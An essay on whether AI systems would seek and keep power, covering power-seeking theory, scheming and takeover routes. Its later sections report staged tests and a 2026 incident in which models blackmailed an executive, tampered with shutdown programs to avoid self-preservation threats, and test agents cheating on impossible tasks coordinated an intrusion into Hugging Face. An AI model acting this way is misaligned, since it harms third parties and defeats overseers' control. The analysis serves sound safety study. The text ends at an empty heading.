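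Tarsney finds that power-seeking is easier to predict when the power available is close to total. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, and an agent with little influence might run large risks to get it. His result is therefore most informative about systems with a realistic chance of near-total control. The good behaviour of weaker systems is less reassuring than it looks, because they may never have had enough to gain from misbehaving.

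All of this depends on how closely AI systems resemble maximisers. Tarsney calls the resemblance a substantive assumption, and Grace points out that no physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too hard. She imagines a range of devices that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, from an ordinary thermostat, to thermostats that also control the windows, to a machine that buys research and builds a mining empire, all to hold that temperature. A useful system may be far from that extreme. One built from a huge number of learned responses could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

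Grace adds that buyers have reasons to prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Today's agents pursue goals over many steps, but pursuing a task for days is different from seizing every opportunity to advance it. However, buyers also pay for systems that find their own way round obstacles, and some of the harm from an overzealous system falls on people other than the buyer.

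### Goals that nobody intended

Convergence would matter less if developers could simply give a system the right goal, but they run into two problems. The first is reward hacking. Thorstad describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's top edge when it let go. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. The second problem is that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, like the agent that ran past the coin. In a similar experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when placed in a level full of keys.

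As the coin experiment showed, rewards cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small dark dots where nearly every such dot is a fly, because both kinds of frog catch the same flies.

Suppose training leaves a system with an unintended goal that reaches beyond the task at hand, and the system can tell when people are training or testing it and expects a better opportunity later. Misbehaving now would lead developers to change it, and the changed system would no longer pursue the old goal. It therefore has a reason to behave perfectly for the time being, so scheming could arise even in a system that doesn't value deceit for its own sake. Developers might try to punish any sign of power-seeking, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out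 that seeking power often helps a system do well at its tasks, so the combination of rewards and penalties may teach it to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

This reasoning shows that scheming is possible, but not that training commonly produces the sort of goal that leads to it. Thorstad observes that the known examples of wrongly learned goals are far too mild to support the case for a catastrophe, and that many depend on very simple systems. In the coin example, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem.

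### Counting possible goals

One popular argument that AI systems are likely to seek power, and not just that they possibly could, compares how many kinds of system training could produce. In the version Carlsmith gave in a later report on scheming, an honestly aligned system needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and score just as well by pretending to be aligned. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

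Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks cannot work at all. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 sums give nonsense for the rest, so counting them would lead us to expect a network that had merely memorised its examples. Real networks learn to add. Training can find good solutions even when bad ones are within reach. In another experiment, it reached a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data, although nearby networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did little better than chance on new data.

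They argue that counting treats every possibility as equally likely, when training strongly favours some over others. Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorem and blogs as TurnTrout, has also rejected counting arguments for this kind of deception. He worries that unsound arguments are shaping policy proposals in Washington.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives the best reply. People notice when a network has only memorised its examples, because it gets new sums wrong, but a schemer gets them right to keep its developers satisfied. The success of ordinary machine learning is therefore good evidence that trained behaviour carries over to similar cases, but much weaker evidence about the goal behind that behaviour. The commenter concedes that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against scheming.

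*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to explain why the question "What share of possible AI goals are friendly?" has no single answer unless we know how the goals come about. Suppose someone draws a straight line across a circle at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside? The answer is one in three if "at random" means picking two points on the rim, one in two if it means picking the line's midpoint along a given radius, and one in four if it means picking the midpoint anywhere in the circle.

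A critic of that essay objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any way of counting. The reply was that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. The likelihood of a result depends on how strongly the selection process pushes toward it, and nobody yet knows how strongly training pushes toward "does not harm people".

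Counting possible motives gives some reason for caution, because it shows that many motives are compatible with good scores in training, but it cannot show how likely scheming is. Refuting an argument for scheming cannot show this either, so Belrose and Pope need positive evidence for their conclusion that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. They offer some, for example that scheming needs chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to fit into a network's layers. That argument is weaker now that models reason at length in writing before they act.

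### Learning values from human writing

A more direct reason for optimism is that language models learn from an enormous record of what people value. An older worry was that a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly might give everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then proposed this plan. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

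Grace also argues that if AI models learn human values as well as they learn faces, the remaining error may be no larger than the differences between one person's values and another's. Grace is responding to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single element, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that endlessly repeats one perfect moment. Faces are fragile in the same way, Grace replies, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image models that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Barnett and colleagues likewise dispute that present methods produce minds with alien preferences, and object that Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim with an analogy to evolution and no testable theory.

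This is a strong answer to the fear that a machine will take orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that it has a hidden goal, because a system can understand morality without acting on it. Orthogonality allows for this, and a schemer would have given Thorstad the same reply about the tumours. Grace accepts this exception. If training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values, its real values could be almost anything. A refusal in a chat is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave three days into a difficult task.

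Human writing contains ambition, revenge and fraud as well as virtue, and it includes many stories about machines that rebel.

### Amodei's middle position

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects both the view that AI systems could never do anything dangerous unprompted and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He rejects the first because models under test have already deceived and blackmailed people. As he describes it, the pessimists' argument for the second is that a model will practise on many tasks in which gaining power helps, learn that power is generally useful, and apply that lesson to the real world. Amodei thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. In his experience, clean theories about how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong.

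He particularly objects to what he calls a hidden assumption, that a model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from. Further training then mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about its work, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goals alone. On this view, developers may be able to train a good character directly, which Anthropic attempts with a written constitution of values and principles.

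Amodei still expects AI models to develop strange motives, some of them dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or come to believe that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. A desire for power could also be part of a model's persona, as it is for someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheming might achieve. Only a fraction of these motives would be persistent and destructive, but one might be enough to make a very capable system dangerous. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk, though first principles don't show it to be inevitable or even probable.

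Critics replied that he had rebutted a weak version of the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the passage about a single narrow goal a clear straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the paperclip machine has one goal only to keep the example simple, and that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would behave the same way because power helps with all of them. Mowshowitz adds that a system guided by virtues or rules could also conclude that it should gain power. He expects the psychological complexity of present models to fall away as they become more capable, much as people who master a field lose their quirks within it.

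Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference, but their content matters. Mowshowitz himself says that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict", and some human values do contradict seizing power. If one of the hundred things a system wants is for people to go on governing themselves, a takeover would conflict with that goal. How strongly this counts against a takeover depends on how much weight the system gives that value relative to the other ninety-nine, and on whether it holds the value in a form that people would recognise. Both depend on what training instils.

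The critics' answer also does not refute Amodei's point about methods. A system with a hundred goals may still work mostly by learned habit and character, without searching for whatever plan scores highest. Both sides expect systems to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. They disagree about whether this will turn a humanlike character into something close to a maximiser or just make that character more consistent. Experience with present models cannot settle this, because the critics' prediction is about much more capable systems.

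### What is proved, what is plausible and what is open

| Claim | Standing | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| For most arrangements of rewards, the best plan keeps options open | Theorem | Agents that act optimally; says nothing about which rewards training produces |
| Near-absolute power attracts almost any agent that maximises expected utility | Close to a theorem | Real systems resembling such agents, and having a chance at that much power |
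| High ability can go with almost any goal | Plausible, and widely accepted as a claim about possibility | A narrow definition of intelligence |
| Agents with long-term goals will often have some reason to avoid shutdown | Plausible generalisation | Goals that are not conditional on people's approval |
| Training can leave a system with a goal nobody intended | Plausible generalisation, with small demonstrations | How far the errors grow or shrink in more capable systems |
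| Training will often produce capable systems with dangerous hidden goals | Open empirical question | What training favours, which counting cannot reveal |
| Values learned from human text will govern what a system does when the stakes are high | Open empirical question | Behaviour when a system believes nobody is watching |
| Systems become more single-minded as they become more capable | Open empirical question | Evidence from systems that do not exist yet |

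Anyone who puts a very high or very low probability on Carlsmith's power-seeking premise is therefore relying on a view about the open questions, whether or not they say so. The theorems cannot settle the probability, because they rest on assumptions about agents that may not hold for trained models. A fair summary for a general audience is that a capable AI system could have a reason to resist shutdown even if its task was harmless. Both "AI will want power" and "machines have no desires, so they can't be a threat" are too strong.

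## Judging whether AI systems could gain power and keep it

A system with a reason to resist shutdown may still be unable to do it. Even if some capable AI systems do seek power against people's will, Carlsmith's disempowerment premise holds only if they win that power from governments, armies, companies and billions of people, and then keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A system that controlled a power grid for a week would meet the first condition briefly but not the second.

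An AI system would also need an opportunity to gain power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the danger from a capable system depends on the importance of the equipment around it, its channels to the outside world, and the actions its operators allow. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that manages a company's cloud-computing account might run on the same model, but only the agent could set up new servers.

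People who expect a takeover describe three main routes. One system could get far ahead of everyone else and seize control, many systems of roughly human ability could act together, or people could hand over decisions until they cannot take them back.

### One system far ahead of the rest

Bostrom and MIRI both describe a superintelligence that takes over before anyone can organise a response. It would need a large lead, because a rival system of similar ability might expose or fight it. It would have to avoid alarming people while it was still weak, and turn its plans into control of physical things such as power stations and factories. Its first open move would have to succeed, or at least leave it able to try again.

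A laboratory six months ahead of its competitors has a modest advantage at the present pace of progress. If AI had begun to improve itself very quickly, six months might be long enough to produce a system that no competitor could match. This is why debates about a sudden takeover often become debates about recursive self-improvement.

### Can AI keep improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI models designs and builds a more capable one with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and many other companies are pursuing it. Some researchers hope it will bring a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear that other abilities would improve faster than alignment and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly surpass people.

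A weak form of the process already exists. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, had helped to engineer itself, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). An explosion requires much more. Suppose one advance speeds up research enough to produce a second advance r times as large, which produces a third r times as large as the second, and so on. If r is 0.7, each advance is smaller than the last, and the total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times the first advance. If r is 1.1, each advance is bigger than the last, and the total keeps growing until something else, such as the supply of chips, stops it. Engineers would see AI helping to build AI in both cases, so they couldn't tell from that alone which case they were in.

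The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something closer to the first case. In his early 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models have become central to developing new ones, but he thinks progress will in hindsight look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He calls the process "lossy" because friction cancels out much of the gain.

Some of the friction comes from the work itself. Agents are good at raising a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and Lambert says the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the challenge of good post-training. Company politics also adds friction. Computing is expensive, people decide who gets it, and he thinks a company is unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI models to experiment with on their own.

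Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents, and illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job, and one worker must do the rest, then the most the job can speed up is

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

If 10,000 agents split 90% of the research between them, the work goes just under 10 times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before. A million agents would barely improve on that. Going much faster requires shrinking the part that agents can't split, which at present includes a good deal of human judgement and waiting for experiments to finish.

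Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers in a data centre at one problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. This is strong evidence against his point about numbers, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. AI research is harder to check, because a new training method may need weeks of expensive computing before anyone knows whether it works. His point about company politics still stands, but it depends on human choices, and a company that feared losing to a competitor could decide to give its models more freedom.

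According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic has sketched three futures and judges the middle one most likely, in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people stay in charge of developing the models. Outside reviews suggest that its models are getting closer to the point where people's control of development would be in doubt. In May 2026, METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, partly because later evidence indicated that it could not do the research in key fields. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk as low, this time for the mid-July models, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

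### Many systems acting together

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that even AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training can run many copies once training ends. He used a forecast in which the first human-level AI arrived around 2036, and calculated that the computers that had trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, which might take their number into the billions.

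The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Computers that could run 300 million copies could run only 3 million if each copy reasoned at such length that it needed a hundred times as much computing. Three million is about the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. A workforce that size would be formidable, but it could hardly rival human civilisation, at least until it grew.

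Numbers would help the AIs only if they worked together. Copies of one model have the same weights, so an aim that training gave to one is probably present in all. That shared aim would make them allies if every copy wanted the world to contain more paperclips, but competitors if every copy wanted resources for itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers worry about agents colluding or failing in the same way at the same time, but that there is little evidence on either.

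The AIs would also need computers that people could not switch off, and people or robots to do physical work for them. Karnofsky argues that people would provide much of this themselves by putting AI in charge of businesses, machines and perhaps weapons because it was profitable. The systems could behave well in the meantime and act once enough computers were out of people's reach. He concedes that the details are speculative. He compares the AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies as much as we would about those humans.

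### A handover that people cannot reverse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI systems could gain power without plotting or a sudden jump in ability. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, shop and protest, but mainly because all three depend on human labour and thought to function. That dependence would disappear if AI did the work better and more cheaply.

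In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI took over most of the work, wages would shrink, and more of the economy would serve whoever or whatever held the money. Governments would also need their citizens less. They now rely on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

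They argue that having the state tax AI and share out the proceeds would move the problem without solving it, because people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it. In the same way, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would need more control over what they read and watch.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people might stay rich for a long time while their influence fades. In the absolute kind, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares in an AI-driven economy might not protect anyone for long. Among other comparisons, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

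This route requires that AI becomes better value than people in nearly every important role, that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and that people fail to agree on limits even while they still have votes and armies. None of these conditions is certain to be met. The comparison with oil states works less well for Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers, though Norway still needs its people for everything else.

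*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption does need defending, because AI companies depend on investors, paying customers and political permission, and mass unemployment could disrupt all three. But an interruption would stop the handover of power altogether only if it lasted and happened in every leading country.

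### Warnings and chances to intervene

| Route | Warning people might get | When they could best intervene |
|---|---|---|
| One system far ahead | Perhaps none in public; inside the laboratory, a sharp rise in the research that AI does unaided | Before the laboratory lets AI run its research without close checks |
| Many systems together | Scattered incidents, such as agents using computers without permission or covering for each other | While people control the computers and can still run essential services themselves |
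| Gradual handover | Years of it, including falling wages and decisions that nobody can explain | At any stage, though the cost of reversal rises with dependence |

More warning does not guarantee a better response. Karnofsky compares the second route to a civil war, where signs of trouble come first but unrest can still turn into fighting quickly. In a gradual handover, each sign has an innocent explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. If patients get better care overall, most hospitals will reasonably keep the AI, even though this makes it harder to do without later.

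Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, the proportion of big corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. The effects on individual users are also worth measuring. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, cautions that following an AI's advice is not disempowering in itself, but can be if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with values that are not their own.

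The remedies differ as well. Keeping an agent's permissions narrow and ensuring people can shut down its servers helps against the first two routes, but does little about a gradual handover in which every system does what its owner asked. For that, Kulveit and colleagues consider requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the more people will try to get round it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

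### What intelligence cannot do by itself

The physicist who blogs as titotal argues that an AI could not invent a decisive new technology just by thinking hard, as it often does in stories about a sudden takeover. The equations that govern atoms are impossible to solve exactly for all but the simplest materials, so scientists use approximations and check them in the laboratory. A far more intelligent AI would face the same equations, and would also need experiments that take time, equipment and several failures. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, likewise argues that intelligence doesn't remove the need to try things out in the world.

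This objection makes the fastest stories much less believable. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can outdo specialists when all the relevant information is on the page. They do not refute the objection, because a proof needs no laboratory, while a new material or machine has to work in conditions that nobody has fully described.

The objection is weaker against the other routes. Karnofsky's copies would not need any technology that people lacked, and in a gradual handover people supply the laboratories and factories. Even a single superior system might get its experiments done by working openly as a research assistant for years. So the need for experiments mostly slows a takeover down, which helps people only if they use the extra time to notice what is happening.

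### How fast AI gets into positions of power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it and organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly and with particular caution where mistakes could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and they think people can control how capability turns into power.

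Figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give this view mixed support. In the United States, general-purpose AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, and the share of workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. But reported use was 18% in the information sector and only 1.4% in construction and agriculture. In many poorer countries, fewer than one person in ten used it.

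None of these figures measures how much authority people have given AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter counts as a user, and so does a bank that lets an agent move money. The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 suggests that many people will give an agent broad permissions as soon as it is convenient, as Summer Yue did with her inbox. Hospitals and armies may well be slower to do so.

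Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a gradual handover to take decades and to doubt that Karnofsky's copies would soon run the economy. It protects less against the first route, because AI companies are among the fastest to adopt their own products. A system that improved itself inside a laboratory could become very capable before slower industries, such as construction, had learned to use its predecessor.

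### One rogue system against many other AIs

A rogue system would probably not be the only capable AI. Other companies and governments would have their own, and they would also have legal authority, the help of the police and far more computers. LeCun relies on this sort of defence when he says that a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from one system's failure.

This answer is convincing against a single rogue AI without a great lead over other systems. Karnofsky objects that it assumes the other systems are on our side. If AIs in general had aims that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate with one another, having more of them would increase the danger.

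The disagreement is about whether AI systems tend to fail together. Suppose five defending systems each have a one in ten chance of missing the attack or joining it. All five will fail in one case out of 100,000 if their faults are unrelated, but in one case out of ten if they all have the same fault. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, because companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text. It is closer to one in ten for a company that uses copies of a model to monitor that same model. Such a company could reduce the risk by using monitors from different developers and keeping some checks that don't rely on AI.

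Using AI systems to defend against other AI systems could also create a new problem. If people came to depend on the defending systems and could no longer judge how well they worked, the defence would itself be a step in the handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Why extinction is harder than takeover

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes the most direct study of whether AI could kill everyone, which he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether AI would want to kill everyone, and examined nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible means.

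The team found that humans would be very hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. Even a war using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors, the team concluded. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team could not rule out extinction through deliberately engineered disease or extreme, deliberate heating of the planet. Both would be immensely difficult, and Vermeer judged that neither could happen by accident.

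He says an AI would need to aim for human extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to conceal what it is doing, and be able to keep operating without people afterwards. The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing.

The last requirement matters for a takeover too. As long as AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, a system trying to stay in operation would defeat its own aim by killing them. It would do better to keep them working, which is one reason to think that takeover without extinction is the more achievable outcome.

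The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective is easier to dispute. People have driven many animal species to extinction without meaning to, by taking the land they lived on. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar end for humanity, in which AI-run industries take the resources people need and nobody decides to kill them. In MIRI's argument, too, human deaths are a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The RAND study considered three known threats, so it is of little help in predicting what a superintelligence might do with technology that does not exist yet. It is a good answer to anyone who assumes that extinction would be easy, but it has almost no bearing on the probability of a takeover.

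### Where capability stood at the end of 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves onto new computers. Models had shown some of the necessary skills separately in laboratories, but loss of control would require them to combine those skills over long periods outside the laboratory.

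Part of that judgement was already becoming dated when it was published, because the self-replication results the report charted came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were by then well behind the best models. The report also noted that the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By December 2026, agents were regularly finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. The view Brookings published in 2025, that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, is now out of date.

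The judgement also came before the summer's incidents. Agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and other agents acted against real people during a test described in the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later assessments do not settle how much these incidents affect that judgement. In August, the 2026 Singapore Consensus again called current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, but it cited the International AI Safety Report for this, so it adds little independent support. In September, the UN's scientific panel declined to make a prediction.

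METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to a recent measurement. It concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Keeping one running after the company noticed would be much harder, and gaining lasting power over a country would be harder still. None of these assessments concludes that present systems could do that.

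In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. They found only two studies on whether AI can replicate by itself, and their results conflicted. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments may always lag behind the best systems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a similar complaint about the tools for detecting loss of control.

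Better studies could close some of these gaps, but perhaps not the most important one, which is whether an AI system could escape and survive. The most convincing test would be to let one try in the real world, but Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run tests that realistic.

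## Reading the evidence from tests and real incidents

With a fully realistic test ruled out, evidence about what AI agents do against orders comes from staged tests, which models may recognise as tests, and from accidents, which are real but hard to reconstruct. News reports of both tend to leave out the details that decide how much a case proves. Four questions recover most of them:

1. What did people tell the system to do? Breaking a clear order is a different fault from following a muddled one.
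2. Which safeguards were off? Developers often remove filters and monitors to measure a model's full ability, so a result may not carry over to the product that customers use.
3. What did the system appear to be after? This means the aim that its actions and written reasoning point to.
4. Who checked, and what could they see?

METR has proposed a longer list of questions for formal investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list also includes whether training rewarded the behaviour and whether the system would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Outsiders can rarely answer either question without the company's help.

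### Blackmail at an imaginary company

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main version, the instructions gave the model the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails then showed that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model the same afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

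Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and they could send emails without a person's approval. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail nearly disappeared. A direct order not to misuse personal information greatly reduced it but did not end it.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely agreed. They had put the threat and the secret side by side in a short series of emails and removed milder options. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% rate comes from one scenario that researchers built to elicit blackmail, so it doesn't show how often models blackmail people.

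In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scene was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that this was a test. This complicates the objection that the model was only playing its part in an obvious story, because in that case it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that this was a test. The result also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

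Newer models do better in these tests, but the improvement may be partly real and partly due to the models recognising the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document it published with the model in September 2025, reported almost no misbehaviour in scenarios of this kind. But the model often remarked that someone seemed to be testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with these remarks, misbehaviour rose somewhat.

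### A model that disables its off switch

The other famous experiment comes from Palisade Research, an American non-profit. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) had models solve simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would switch off when the model asked for the next problem. In an early set of trials, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown program in 79 runs out of 100. When it was also instructed to allow the shutdown, it tampered with the program in 7 out of 100. In later trials, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed some resistance, and the rate reached 97% in the worst case.

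The first question matters most here because the models had two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let the computer switch off. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown came first, even if the problems stayed unfinished. The resistance then disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade still found some resistance in its own later trials under explicit orders not to interfere, so ambiguity may not fully explain it.

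On balance, the models seem to have been trying to finish the task. This fits the logic of Omohundro's chess robot, except that a clear statement of priorities was often enough to change what the model did. Better instructions would not help with a system that valued staying in operation for its own sake, but neither experiment shows that such a system exists.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The two primary accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

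OpenAI had told the agents to solve tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program through one named weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The instructions said no other route would count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meant to have no contact with one another or the open internet, and let some run for days.

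Many of the tasks (30–40%, according to the test's designers) were impossible because the named weakness could not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a note for others on an internal service that the agents used to download software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and handed out work to the rest. They set up mailboxes, a system of vetoes and, after a case of mistaken identity, a way to sign messages. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 agents then joined the attack.

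The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's working systems and copied four of its private code collections. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

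OpenAI missed several early signs and did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the download service, which stopped working. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

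The agents ran without several safeguards. OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions included in customers' versions and the second model that reviews risky actions. But the models did have some training in good behaviour. Wijk and colleagues established that neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with any request. About 5% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The rest used an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent.

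After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attack systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the production instructions and software. This is the most reassuring figure in either account, though it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. It is also less reassuring for a company with tens of thousands of agents than for a customer with one, because a single agent started the message board and the others followed.

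### A passing score at any price

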